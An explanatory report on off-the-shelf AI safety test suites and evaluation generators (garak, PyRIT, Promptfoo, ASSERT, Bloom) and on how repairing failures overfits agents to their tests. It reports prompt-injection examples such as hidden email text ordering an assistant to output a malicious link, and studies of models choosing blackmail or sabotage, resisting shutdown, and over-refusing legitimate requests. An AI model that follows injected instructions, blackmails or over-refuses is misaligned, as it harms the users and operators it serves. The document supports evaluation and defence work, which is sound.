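# Vendor-supplied AI safety test suites and the risk of optimizing to the test

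## What off-the-shelf safety tests are and who uses them

An off-the-shelf AI safety test is a ready-made test that checks whether an AI system does things it should not do, such as leaking private data or obeying a stranger who tells it to ignore its rules. The company that uses the system downloads or buys a test suite (a set of test cases with rules for scoring the system's responses), or runs software that produces one, instead of writing the test itself. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison last updated in November, covers sixteen such tools, ten open source and six commercial.

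### Developers, deployers and vendors

A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the language model. A deployer, such as a bank with a support chatbot, puts an AI system into use, usually one that runs on another company's model. A vendor supplies the test suite or the tool that generates it. One company can have several of these roles, and Microsoft has all three.

Model developers test their own models, and some now let outsiders test them too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. This is only somewhat useful to a bank, because none of those assessors has seen the bank's chatbot, which consists of the model plus the bank's written instructions, the tools the chatbot can operate and the data it can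 read.

Researchers who study industry practice, such as van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) in *Results-Actionability Gap*, separate model-level from product-level evaluation. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, came to the same distinction through experience. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that two applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks. One of its examples is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and output a malicious link. A model on its own has no inbox, so a model-level test cannot include this attack.

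The software around a model can change its safety scores, but the effect varies by software and by model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's calls and passes information between them). Two scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a task among several calls, lowered them by 7.3 points. Some of that drop may come from the measurement, because the splitting often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and question format alone shifted scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. Some individual models' scores changed much more than the averages, and in opposite directions. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered Claude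 Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A deployer could not have predicted either result from the model's score without a scaffold, which is reason enough to test the configuration that customers will use.

### A refund agent under test

Suppose an online shop deploys a customer-service agent that may refund up to $100 and must pass larger refund requests to a human. The agent can look up orders and issue payments.

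A test case is an input for this agent and a rule for scoring what it does. For example, the agent should pay when a customer asks for $60 back for a broken kettle, but should not pay when a customer writes that a manager has approved $400. The second case is adversarial. Red teaming means trying adversarial inputs on purpose, by hand or with software. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. A prompt injection puts such an instruction inside material the agent reads, such as the delivery note on an order.

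Another AI model, called the judge, usually decides whether each of the thousands of responses passed. Judges make mistakes, so Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from an imaginary "oracle" that always applies the real success criteria correctly. The shop wants the oracle's verdicts but has only the judge's. For example, a judge that reads only the chat will pass an agent that writes a polite refusal but issues the $400 anyway.

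The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial test cases in which the system did something it should have refused or avoided. If the shop runs 200 attacks and 12 of them get an oversized refund, the rate is 12/200, or 6%. The rate depends on the agent, but also on which attacks were used, who judged them and how many attempts each attack got. If an attack works 10% of the time on a single attempt, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent attempts, even though the agent and the attack are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities of this sort, and that a lower rate often does not support the conclusion that one system is safer than another.

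Last, a held-out test is one that played no part in building, fixing or choosing the system. If the shop reads its 12 failures, adds an instruction never to trust claims of prior approval, and reruns the same 200 attacks, those attacks are no longer held out, because the shop used them to write the fix. Fifty new attacks from a colleague who had seen neither the suite nor the fix would be held out until the shop began using them to repair the agent too.

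### Prompt sets, scanners and generators

Fixed prompt sets are the simplest product. Researchers call them safety benchmarks, which *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines as curated datasets combined with scoring metrics. Universities and companies publish them, mostly for free, on subjects such as toxicity, social bias and misinformation. The paper cites a review that examined 210 of them. How many deployers use them is much less clear, even to their makers. One of the five benchmark developers interviewed for the paper had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone had adopted it. The interviewees who worked in industry relied on internal red teaming, user logs and user feedback for their own products, rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are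 too few to establish what the industry does, but the refund shop would get little from a public set of toxic prompts, because none of them would test its $100 limit.

Attack scanners send attacks to a running system and check its responses. The three best known are garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, all open source.

The chipmaker NVIDIA maintains garak with outside contributors. *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, compares it to Nmap, a program that finds machines on a network by sending packets and analysing the answers. Garak's "probes" send prompts to a large language model (LLM), and its "detectors" examine the replies. The project's website, NVIDIA's *garak*, gives its purpose as lifting "the LLM security poverty line".

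Microsoft's red team developed PyRIT, which suits people who want to script their own attacks, including long conversations that several AI models write and refine. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that the team used it in more than 100 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues, from the same team, count a little over 80 operations covering more than 100 products as of October 2024, so the first figure may be a count of products.

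Microsoft has since built a second tool, RAMPART, on PyRIT, for engineers instead of security researchers. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes it as a framework in which teams turn past incidents and successful attacks into tests that rerun automatically whenever the software changes. Because a language model's answers vary, a RAMPART test can run repeatedly and pass if enough of the runs are safe, for example at least 80%. An agent that paid out the $400 in one run out of five would pass that test. RAMPART's evaluators can also inspect which tools an agent used, so they can catch an agent that politely refuses a payment in its reply but makes it anyway.

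Promptfoo began as a side project of Ian Webster, who led a language-model engineering team at the chat company Discord, and became a company in 2024. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes how Promptfoo's platform converses with a customer's application as an attacker would, records what works and uses that to refine the next attempt.

Evaluation generators use AI models to turn a written description of wanted or unwanted behaviour into a test suite, then run and score it. Microsoft released one, ASSERT, on 2 June 2026. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) argues for it by saying that generic benchmarks miss failures because they aren't written around a particular company's policies. The shop could give ASSERT its refund policy and get refund tests back. Anthropic released a similar tool, Bloom, as open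 source in December 2025. Evaluation generators overlap with scanners, since Promptfoo also uses AI models to fit its attacks to the application it is testing.

### How widely deployers use them

Good usage figures do not exist for most of these tools, but GitHub, which hosts their code, counts stars, which are roughly bookmarks. On 9 November 2026, Agent Security Index recorded 26,998 stars for Promptfoo, 9,967 for garak and 4,777 for PyRIT. All three had released new versions since the start of September. The index's list of sixteen includes neither ASSERT nor Bloom. Microsoft named five launch partners for ASSERT (CrewAI, Arize AI, LiteLLM, Pipecat and Pydantic), but they all make software for AI developers, so the list is little evidence of how many deployers have run it.

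Promptfoo has published more, but the numbers conflict. The Next Web credited it with more than 125,000 developers and over 30 companies in the Fortune 500, the list of the largest American companies by revenue. OpenAI (2026), in a statement that March, put it at over 25 percent of the Fortune 500, which would be more than 125 companies. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, gave the same share and added that 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 of them active each month. Different dates and definitions explain part of the gap. The lower figures date from a funding round in July 2025, and the company count covered only those running the enterprise platform in production. The founders counted any company where a team relies on Promptfoo, which would include teams using the free version. All of these numbers come from Promptfoo or its buyer, and none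 isolates safety testing, because developers also use the tool to compare prompts and models for quality.

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to acquire Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. The parties did not disclose terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026), but CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cited a valuation of about $119 million from the data firm PitchBook. Completion was subject to customary conditions, and the deal appears to have closed. The project's GitHub page now describes Promptfoo as "part of OpenAI", and a copy of the page's text from the spring dates the change to Promptfoo's update of 16 March. The code remains open source and still works with other companies' models, so OpenAI now owns a popular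 tool for testing both its own models and its rivals'.

Other companies have also moved to buy three of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index lists. The security company Zscaler announced in November 2025 that it was buying SPLX, and the software company Anaconda announced in August 2026 that it was buying Enkrypt AI. CrowdStrike, another security company, signed an agreement in November 2026 to buy Dreadnode, but the deal had not closed when the index was updated. When OpenAI announced its deal, TechInformed noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer testing or protection features within their own AI platforms.

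### Why deployers do not write their own

Companies use off-the-shelf tests partly because of price. Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, and Enkrypt AI, the only one of the six commercial platforms with public prices, charges $149 a month for its cheapest paid plan. Either costs far less than a specialist's salary. Many companies also have nobody whose main job is testing. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task and 25.9% had no explicit criteria for what counted as good. The survey covered product quality in general, but safety probably gets no better treatment. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) is a tutorial for a team in this position. The team has already shipped an internal chatbot when the security department asks whether anyone has tried to jailbreak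 it, and it wants an answer that day, using hardware it already owns.

AI teams are more often short of safety expertise than of money. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) states that most AI development teams lack dedicated safety expertise. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of several years of research, points to more than 120 papers in which even the people assigned to such work often lacked the training for it. A ready-made tool helps by supplying attacks that the deployer would not have thought of. But the same review finds that practitioners sometimes misuse these tools or misread the results, and interpreting the results may take considerable expertise even when the tool is easy to run.

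Customers can also give AI suppliers a reason to run safety tests. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) quotes a Futurum Group analyst who says enterprises require red teaming and behavioural testing before agents touch production systems. Webster and D'Angelo wrote that adversarial tests were the biggest blockers to shipping AI, especially at large companies. They sell a solution to this problem, so their claim calls for some caution, but it is plausible that suppliers need test results to win contracts.

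### When the score becomes the goal

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. A test suite's pass rate becomes a target as soon as a sale or a launch depends on it.

For deployers this creates three risks. Overfitting to the suite happens when a system improves on the suite's tests but not on held-out tests of the same behaviour. For example, the refund agent might learn to turn down customers who mention a manager's approval but keep paying those who mention a lawyer's. A shared blind spot is a kind of failure that a suite does not test for, so all deployers relying on the suite miss it. If a popular scanner does not test for instructions hidden in delivery notes, a thousand shops can pass it with agents that are all vulnerable to them. False assurance is more confidence in a system's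 safety than the test result supports. The shop's directors would have it if they took a 0% attack success rate on 200 known attacks to mean that nobody can cheat the agent, and raised its refund limit to $5,000.

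## How an evaluation generator turns a written policy into tests

The owners of the refund agent could think up 200 attacks themselves, or they could have an evaluation generator write the tests from their refund policy. The generator saves work because an AI model makes most of the decisions: what the policy covers, which situations to try, what the pretend customer writes and whether the agent passed. The score depends on all of these decisions. Microsoft and Anthropic have published enough about their generators, ASSERT and Bloom, for an outsider to follow each decision.

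### ASSERT, from specification to verdict

Microsoft counts four stages in its launch post, *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, but names five steps because it splits the first stage in two. The developer does their own writing before any of these steps. Microsoft's worked example is a travel-planning agent with five tools for searching flights, searching hotels, checking the weather, checking travel advisories and validating a budget.

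The developer starts by writing down what the agent should not do. The travel planner's specification, published in full on the website for Microsoft's *ASSERT* project, lists three quality failures and three safety failures. The quality failures are using the wrong tool or skipping a required one, exceeding the user's budget, and making up details such as flight numbers. The safety failures are stereotyping travellers or destinations, obeying malicious instructions hidden in search results, and agreeing with bad or dangerous itineraries. A separate note describes the agent and its tools.

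An AI model then defines these phrases. A "bad" itinerary, for example, could be a trip through a war zone, a 25-minute flight connection or a week in Tokyo on $300. Microsoft calls this step systematization and takes the method from *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). The model surveys the literature on the concept and simulates a panel of experts who propose observable signs of it over several rounds. It then drafts, criticises and redrafts a "concept spec", which is a set of patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a target group and expresses hate toward it. The first slot can hold a religion, a race or a disability, the second can hold a slur, a negative stereotype or a comparison to animals, and each combination is a separate thing to test for.

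The evidence for this method is thin. Agarwal and colleagues tried it with OpenAI's o3 model on two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. Two experts, both co-authors of the paper, each graded the results for one concept from 1 to 5. The panel method got a 1 for clarity on both concepts, while a single prompt with no panel got a 1 and a 4. Published human definitions that the researchers translated into the same format got a 1 and a 2, so the task itself may be hard. The main failure was inconsistency. For example, the panel's definition of "target group" named some characteristics that were missing from the list of values for that slot, so tests built from the list would miss hate against those groups. The panel's advantage is that it leaves a record of its reasoning that a person can check.

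Next, the model converts the concept spec into a taxonomy, a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours that the developer can edit. The travel planner's configuration file asks for six categories, and Microsoft displays six. The permitted one is planning a valid itinerary within the budget. The five forbidden ones are inventing prices or hotel availability, ignoring the budget, skipping the budget check, agreeing with unrealistic plans, and obeying instructions planted in travel content. The list omits stereotyping, which the specification explicitly forbids. It may be an illustration rather than the output of a real run, but such omissions matter because ASSERT writes its tests from the taxonomy. The judge's rubric does mention stereotyping, so the judge could flag a stereotype that came up by accident, but ASSERT would have no category of tests designed to provoke one. Microsoft's *Best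 Practices for using ASSERT* tells developers to read the taxonomy before they run anything else.

The third step is to write the test cases, both harmless and adversarial. ASSERT stratifies them, spreading them across conditions that the developer names. The travel planner has two conditions, the type of traveller and the type of trip. By default, ASSERT generates three levels of each (for traveller, say, a backpacker, a family and an elderly couple). Six categories, three travellers and three trips make 54 combinations. The demonstration has only five test cases, three single prompts and two conversations, so it leaves at least 49 combinations untested. A run with the default settings would have 100 prompts and 100 conversations.

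ASSERT then runs the cases against the real agent. In the conversations, an AI model plays the traveller for up to six turns. The tool records a trace of the agent's replies, tool calls, the results of those calls, and its intermediate decisions. The trace would show, for example, that the agent had approved a trip's cost without calling the budget tool. Because the agent's actions are real, Microsoft's *Concepts* warns that tests can delete data or send messages. The online shop would therefore want to disconnect its refund agent from the bank before testing it.

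Last, the judge scores each trace. It gives a label, a reason, a citation to the policy in the taxonomy that the agent broke, and the turn or action where it happened. Its built-in checks are whether the agent violated the policy and whether it refused something it should have done, which is called over-refusal. On the same five scenarios, the travel planner over-refused in two cases (40%) and violated policy in three (60%). Microsoft keeps the two figures separate because a developer who saw only the violations might tell the agent to be stricter and end up with more refusals.

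Neither figure is strong evidence about the travel planner itself. Even if the five cases were a random sample of what travellers ask, three violations in five would be consistent with a true violation rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The configuration also uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, for every job in the pipeline (creating the taxonomy, writing the tests, playing the traveller and judging), though Microsoft recommends using the strongest model available for each.

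### How Microsoft validated ASSERT

In the first of two internal studies, Microsoft compared ASSERT's tests with tests from a more direct approach that started from the same written intent. The study covered five behaviours, including sycophancy and unsafe health guidance, and three target models. ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and included about half as many saturated cases, in which every model behaves the same way. They also produced about 1.5 times as many responses worth inspecting and separated stronger from weaker systems more than four times as strongly.

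This is decent evidence that making the concept explicit works better than just asking a model for tests. But these numbers are all ratios to a baseline that Microsoft built itself. Coverage that is 1.2 times as high could mean 48% of the intended behaviour instead of 40%, or 96% instead of 80%, and which of these is true would matter a great deal to a deployer.

In the second study, AI judges scored complete test sets for more than ten behaviours, and people reviewed a sample of the verdicts. The judges typically agreed with people on 80–90% of cases, while people agreed with each other on about 90%. Even a small rate of judging errors can distort a score when real failures are rare. Subject-matter experts also read 15 generated datasets and found them generally well aligned with the intended policies. Microsoft warns against treating a result as a compliance certification.

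### Bloom and its seed file

Anthropic built Bloom to help researchers measure how often a model shows a particular trait, such as flattery or resistance to being shut down. Bloom works in four stages: understanding, ideation, rollout and judgment (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025).

In the understanding stage, a model reads a description of the behaviour and any example conversations, then writes an account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters. Later stages reuse this account, partly so that their models do not refuse to write unpleasant tests. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios. Each specifies a situation, a simulated user, the instructions for the tested model and an example of how the behaviour might appear.

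During rollout, a model runs each scenario with the tested model. It writes the user's messages and simulates the results of any tool calls, adapting as it goes. The conversation ends at the turn limit, or earlier if the model running the test determines that it has elicited the behaviour. In one experiment with a 25-turn limit, 45% of the conversations ended early for this reason. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. The main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Another model, the meta-judge, then writes a report on the whole suite.

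The biggest practical difference between Bloom and ASSERT is that Bloom invents the tools. If the online shop used Bloom to test the model behind its refund agent, Bloom would make up the order system, so the test would never find a flaw in the shop's real payment tool. But the test also wouldn't put anyone's money at risk.

A seed file controls all four stages. It contains the behaviour description, the example conversations, the choice of model for each stage, and settings such as the number of tests and the maximum conversation length. Bloom generates different conversations each time it runs, even from the same seed, so Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the seed file with every result. They found that the elicitation rate generally changed little between repeated runs.

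One setting, diversity, controls what share of the tests are distinct scenarios rather than variations. With 50 tests and a diversity of 0.2, the model invents ten scenarios and writes four variations of each. A deployer who reads "50 tests" in a report could easily miss that they come from only ten scenarios. If one of those scenarios is unrealistic, it spoils five tests.

Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri, its tool for exploring a model's behaviour more broadly, and has handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs' *Pipeline* describes the current version, in which users name the variations they want instead of setting a diversity number. For example, five scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests, counting the five originals.

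### How Anthropic validated Bloom

Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could distinguish a model with a bad habit from one without it. They used instructions to give Claude models ten quirks, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects or becoming increasingly peppy during a conversation. For each quirk, they ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. They hid the instructions from the judge and from the model running the conversations.

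Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, probably because the ordinary model turned out to promote itself about as much as the altered one. In a chart that Anthropic published with the announcement, the ordinary model scores higher, at about 65% against 57%, when Bloom was given example conversations.

Bloom's nine out of ten came from a fairly easy test. The researchers used the same description to plant each quirk and to seed the tests for it, so Bloom was looking for behaviour that matched its description exactly, in models instructed to show it. Real failures are harder to catch because they may not match the written description. For example, the refund agent's policy might forbid refunds over $100, and the agent might follow that rule while paying the same customer $90 five times.

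The researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 (a measure of how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, where 1 means identical rankings). Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed at 0.75. Anthropic reports much lower correlations for other judges, including 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they acknowledge that this probably helped those two, so the lower scores may not mean that the other models are bad judges in general. A deployer who keeps the instructions but switches to another judge can't count on a correlation close to 0.86.

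### What the validation studies left out

Both companies checked whether their tests find the behaviour they target and whether the judge agrees with people. Neither study tested whether fixing a system's failures on the generated tests also improves its results on other tests. This is arguably the most important question for a deployer, since the main reason to run such a tool is to find and fix failures.

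Microsoft's later post, *One requirement, many failure paths*, describes a demonstration agent for bank support that had to verify authorisation before accessing sensitive customer data. ASSERT's tests showed that the agent did this for deposit accounts but not for loans, brokerage accounts or client records. On a fixed set of 72 prompts, the agent broke the rule 8% of the time. A sternly worded instruction reduced this to 6%, and a rule in code that covered every service reduced it to zero.

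The agent also gave in to people who pressured it by claiming unproven authority. For this problem, Microsoft froze 120 new test cases "to validate generalization" and compared the original agent with two repaired versions, one with tougher instructions and one with a separate AI classifier that screened requests. Both repairs eliminated the violations, but the version with tougher instructions mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, while the original agent and the version with the classifier each mishandled 27%.

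This is an improvement on rerunning the old tests, because the agent had not seen the 120 new ones. The repairs worked on the new tests, but ASSERT wrote those too, so the experiment does not show how well the repairs would work against human fraudsters, or even against tests from a different generator.

### How the generating model changes the result

That limitation matters because different generators write different tests, and Anthropic's own experiments provide some of the clearest evidence. Gupta and colleagues gave four models the same definition of political bias and asked each to write 100 scenarios to test for it. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions that asked for the tested model's opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, Grok 4 wrote far more questions charged toward the Democratic side than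 any other model, and Kimi K2 leaned toward conservative ones. A model that is balanced on a dry question about tax brackets might show bias when a user is angry about immigration, and GPT-5's tests would rarely reveal it.

Cultural questions were one of the three types the researchers counted, but none of the four models wrote a significant number of them in any configuration, so changing the generator would not have fixed this gap.

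Next, the researchers kept the scenarios the same and changed only the model that ran the conversations. Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, four models ran the conversations, and Opus 4.1 judged them all. For the quirk of growing peppiness, the altered and ordinary models differed by about six points on the ten-point scale when most of the four models ran the conversations. They differed by about one point when GPT-5 did, so a researcher who had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the quirk was barely there.

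The choice of generator had an even larger effect in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI referees for a horror role-playing game. It tested whether a referee still demands a dice roll when a player tries to talk his way out of it, for example by claiming to be an expert climber, much as a customer might argue for a refund over the limit. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 1,792 cases to the same design, and human game masters reviewed all of them. Across 22 tested models, the average failure rate was 17.00% on the attacks that Gemini wrote and 2.11% on those that GPT wrote. If a company refused to release any model with a failure rate above 5%, an average model would pass on GPT's set and fail on Gemini's. After adjusting for how hard each set was, Chen and colleagues found no sign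 that models did better or worse on tests from their own family.

Other studies have found much smaller effects. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) had a second model rewrite 100 harmful requests, and the tested model's safety scores changed by 3.4 percentage points on average. Safety still fell as the context got longer. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) repeated 51 scenarios with a different generator and found signs of a mild bias when the generator and the tested model came from the same family, but the main pattern held. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) ran Bloom with a small open model and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the generator and judge, and considered the two models interchangeable.

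These findings are compatible if the generator mostly affects how hard the tests are, and has less effect on which conditions cause trouble or which system does better. A deployer could then put some trust in a comparison of two agents on the same generated suite, but much less in an absolute threshold such as 5%. Comparisons can still be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves as judges, and repeated the ranking with different amounts of reasoning by Bloom's own models. Agreement among the rankings was only 0.38, where 1 means they are identical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three varied.

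The generator's safety filters can affect the tests too. Many commercial models decline to write about sensitive subjects, which is a problem when they are asked to write attacks. Microsoft warns that a run with a filtered model usually finishes normally but produces mostly harmless cases. It therefore recommends using versions of GPT-5 or Grok 4 without guardrails to write tests. Deployers who can't get access to those versions may receive a high score without realizing that their tests were too easy.

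### What deployers with different policies still share

Suppose the online shop and a hospital both use ASSERT and follow Microsoft's recommendations. The same models write their tests and GPT-5.4 judges the answers, even though their policies have nothing in common and they may not share a single test case. The tool also comes with the instructions those models use to analyse a policy and write a test.

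According to Microsoft's *ASSERT config reference*, ASSERT requests 25 behaviour categories by default, though the user can change the number, and the judge always starts with the questions about policy violation and over-refusal. A deployer can also name one default model for every stage, as in the travel planner. This is convenient, but a model that tends to overlook a situation when writing tests may also overlook it when judging them.

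Bloom's defaults include the behaviours to test, whereas ASSERT's default fixes only the number of categories, and the deployer's specification supplies their content. Meridian Labs' *Behaviors* lists 21 ready-made behaviours, such as flattery and vulnerability to prompt injection. It also lists two stock variations, one that adds emotional pressure and one that changes a minor detail. Two companies that pick "prompt injection" from the list start from the same description.

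| Part of the test | ASSERT | Bloom | Across deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the tests | GPT-5 or Grok 4 recommended | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the documentation's examples | Shared if they follow the documentation |
| Instructions to that model | Supplied with the tool | Supplied with the tool, and users can add to them | Shared |
| Default categories | 25 categories, two built-in questions for the judge | 21 ready-made behaviours, two stock variations | Shared unless they change them |
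| Judge | GPT-5.4 recommended | Claude Opus 4.6 in the documentation's examples | Shared if they follow the documentation |
| Written policy | The deployer's own | The deployer's own, or a ready-made behaviour | Mostly different |
| Conditions to vary | The deployer names them | The deployer names them or uses the stock ones | Partly different |
| System under test | The deployer's real agent | The chosen model in a simulated setting | Different for ASSERT, often the same for Bloom |
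| Individual test cases | Written from the deployer's taxonomy | Written anew for each suite | Different |

The number of deployers who keep the defaults is unknown. Two of the shared parts, the generating model and the judge, are easy to change. Each takes one line, either in ASSERT's configuration file or in the command that starts Bloom, where users name a model for each role, according to Bloom's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*. The supplied instructions are harder to replace because that requires editing the tool itself.

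## How fixing failures fits a system to its tests

When a deployer runs a suite and finds failures, its team will usually read them, change something and run the tests again, releasing the system when enough of them pass. The change could be a new line in the agent's instructions, a filter that blocks certain requests or, for a company that trains its own model, more training. Large developers follow the same cycle. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, cites a programme of jailbreak testing and "remediation" as part of the evidence that the model is harder to jailbreak than its predecessor.

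A team can fit its agent to a test suite without cheating. It makes sense to fix each failure the suite finds, and it would be negligent not to. But after those fixes the suite is no longer a held-out test, so the score on the last run rises whether or not the agent has become any safer with real customers.

### What repairs do to the score

Suppose the refund agent mishandles 10% of the requests it could receive, and the shop's 200 tests are a fair sample of those requests. On average, 20 tests fail. Suppose the team then fixes each failure as narrowly as possible. For example, it adds an instruction to refuse if a customer called Dana asks for a $400 refund on a kettle and mentions a manager called Bob. With 20 instructions like this, the agent passes all 200 tests. It would still fail about 10% of fresh tests, because almost no customer will send one of those 20 messages.

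Most repairs are broader than that. Let g be the share of the underlying failures that the repairs remove, counting everything customers might send. The failure rate on fresh tests is then

10% × (1 − g).

If g is 0.5, the agent fails 5% of fresh tests, and if g is 0.9, it fails 1%. In both cases it scores 100% on the original suite, as it would if g were zero, so the perfect score gives no information about g, which is what the shop most needs to know. A set of 200 fresh tests would be much more informative, since on average it would produce 20 failures if g were zero, 10 if g were 0.5 and 2 if g were 0.9.

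Even very good repairs can leave g low, because a team can fix only the kinds of failure its tests found. Suppose each repair completely fixes one type of failure. A type that affects 1% of requests has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of never appearing in 200 tests. If ten such types make up the agent's 10% failure rate, the repairs will catch most of them, and the failure rate on fresh requests will fall to about 1.3%. But if the 10% consists of a hundred types that each affect one request in a thousand, each type has an 82% chance of never appearing, and the rate will fall only to about 8.2%. In both cases, the shop would see about 20 failures before the repairs and none after them. Its one clue is how varied the failures are. In the second case nearly all 20 would be of different types, which is a worse sign than 20 failures of a few types.

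An Anthropic experiment shows how poor a guide to g the score on the original tests can be. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4, which chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime 22% of the time on average in fictional test scenarios. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting very similar temptations, and the rate fell to 15%. Transcripts with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. The best repair therefore removed about 95% of the problem on these tests. But training of this kind did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit, so by that measure g was close to zero.

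The researchers then tried a much smaller dataset, in which the model advises users facing their own ethical dilemmas. It achieved the same improvement on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and only this smaller dataset also improved the model's performance on an older version of the audit.

### Choosing the best of fifty

A team can also overfit without fixing anything. Suppose the shop prepares 50 configurations of its agent, with different instructions and settings, and each would pass 90% of all possible tests. It runs each on the same 200 tests and releases the one with the highest score.

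A single configuration passes 180 of the 200 tests on average. Luck moves the number up or down, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.24 tests. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winner should therefore pass about

180 + 2.25 × 4.24 ≈ 189.5 tests,

or about 95%. The shop would think it had halved its failure rate from 10% to 5% by choosing well. On fresh tests, the winner would pass 90%, just like the other 49. A larger suite helps here, because luck matters less. With 2,000 tests, the winner would score about 91.5%.

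This calculation assumes that the configurations make their errors independently, which they almost certainly don't. If all 50 run on the same model, they will tend to fail the same tests, so their scores will differ less and the shop will gain less by picking the highest. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the winner would score about 91.5% on the 200 tests instead of 95%. If the configurations made identical errors, the shop would gain nothing by picking the top scorer, though all the scores could still be too high or too low by chance.

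*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity among 66 image-recognition models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would put the shop's winner at about 93%. Fifty versions of one agent are probably more alike than 66 separately designed models, so the real effect of selection may be even smaller.

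### Asking the same tests many questions

In that example, the shop prepared all 50 configurations before it saw any results. Real teams look at the scores before deciding what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the data, and in the worst case it makes overfitting much more severe.

Running a system on the suite amounts to asking what share of the suite's n items it gets right. The error is the gap between that share and the system's true rate. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) asked how many items it takes to keep the error small for every question. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the analyst sees exact scores, it can grow in direct proportion to the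 number of questions. The worst-case error after k questions is therefore of the order of √(log k/n) for fixed questions and √(k/n) for adaptive ones.

The table converts these formulas to percentage points. The formulas leave out constant factors, so how the figures grow is more meaningful than any single figure.

| Questions (k) | 200 items, fixed | 200 items, adaptive | 10,000 items, fixed | 10,000 items, adaptive |
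|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 22 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 14 | 50 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 16 | 100 | 2.3 | 14 |

To keep the figure to 5 points over 50 questions, the shop would need about 1,600 items if it fixed the questions in advance and 20,000 if it did not. For 100 questions, it would need about 1,800 and 40,000 items, respectively.

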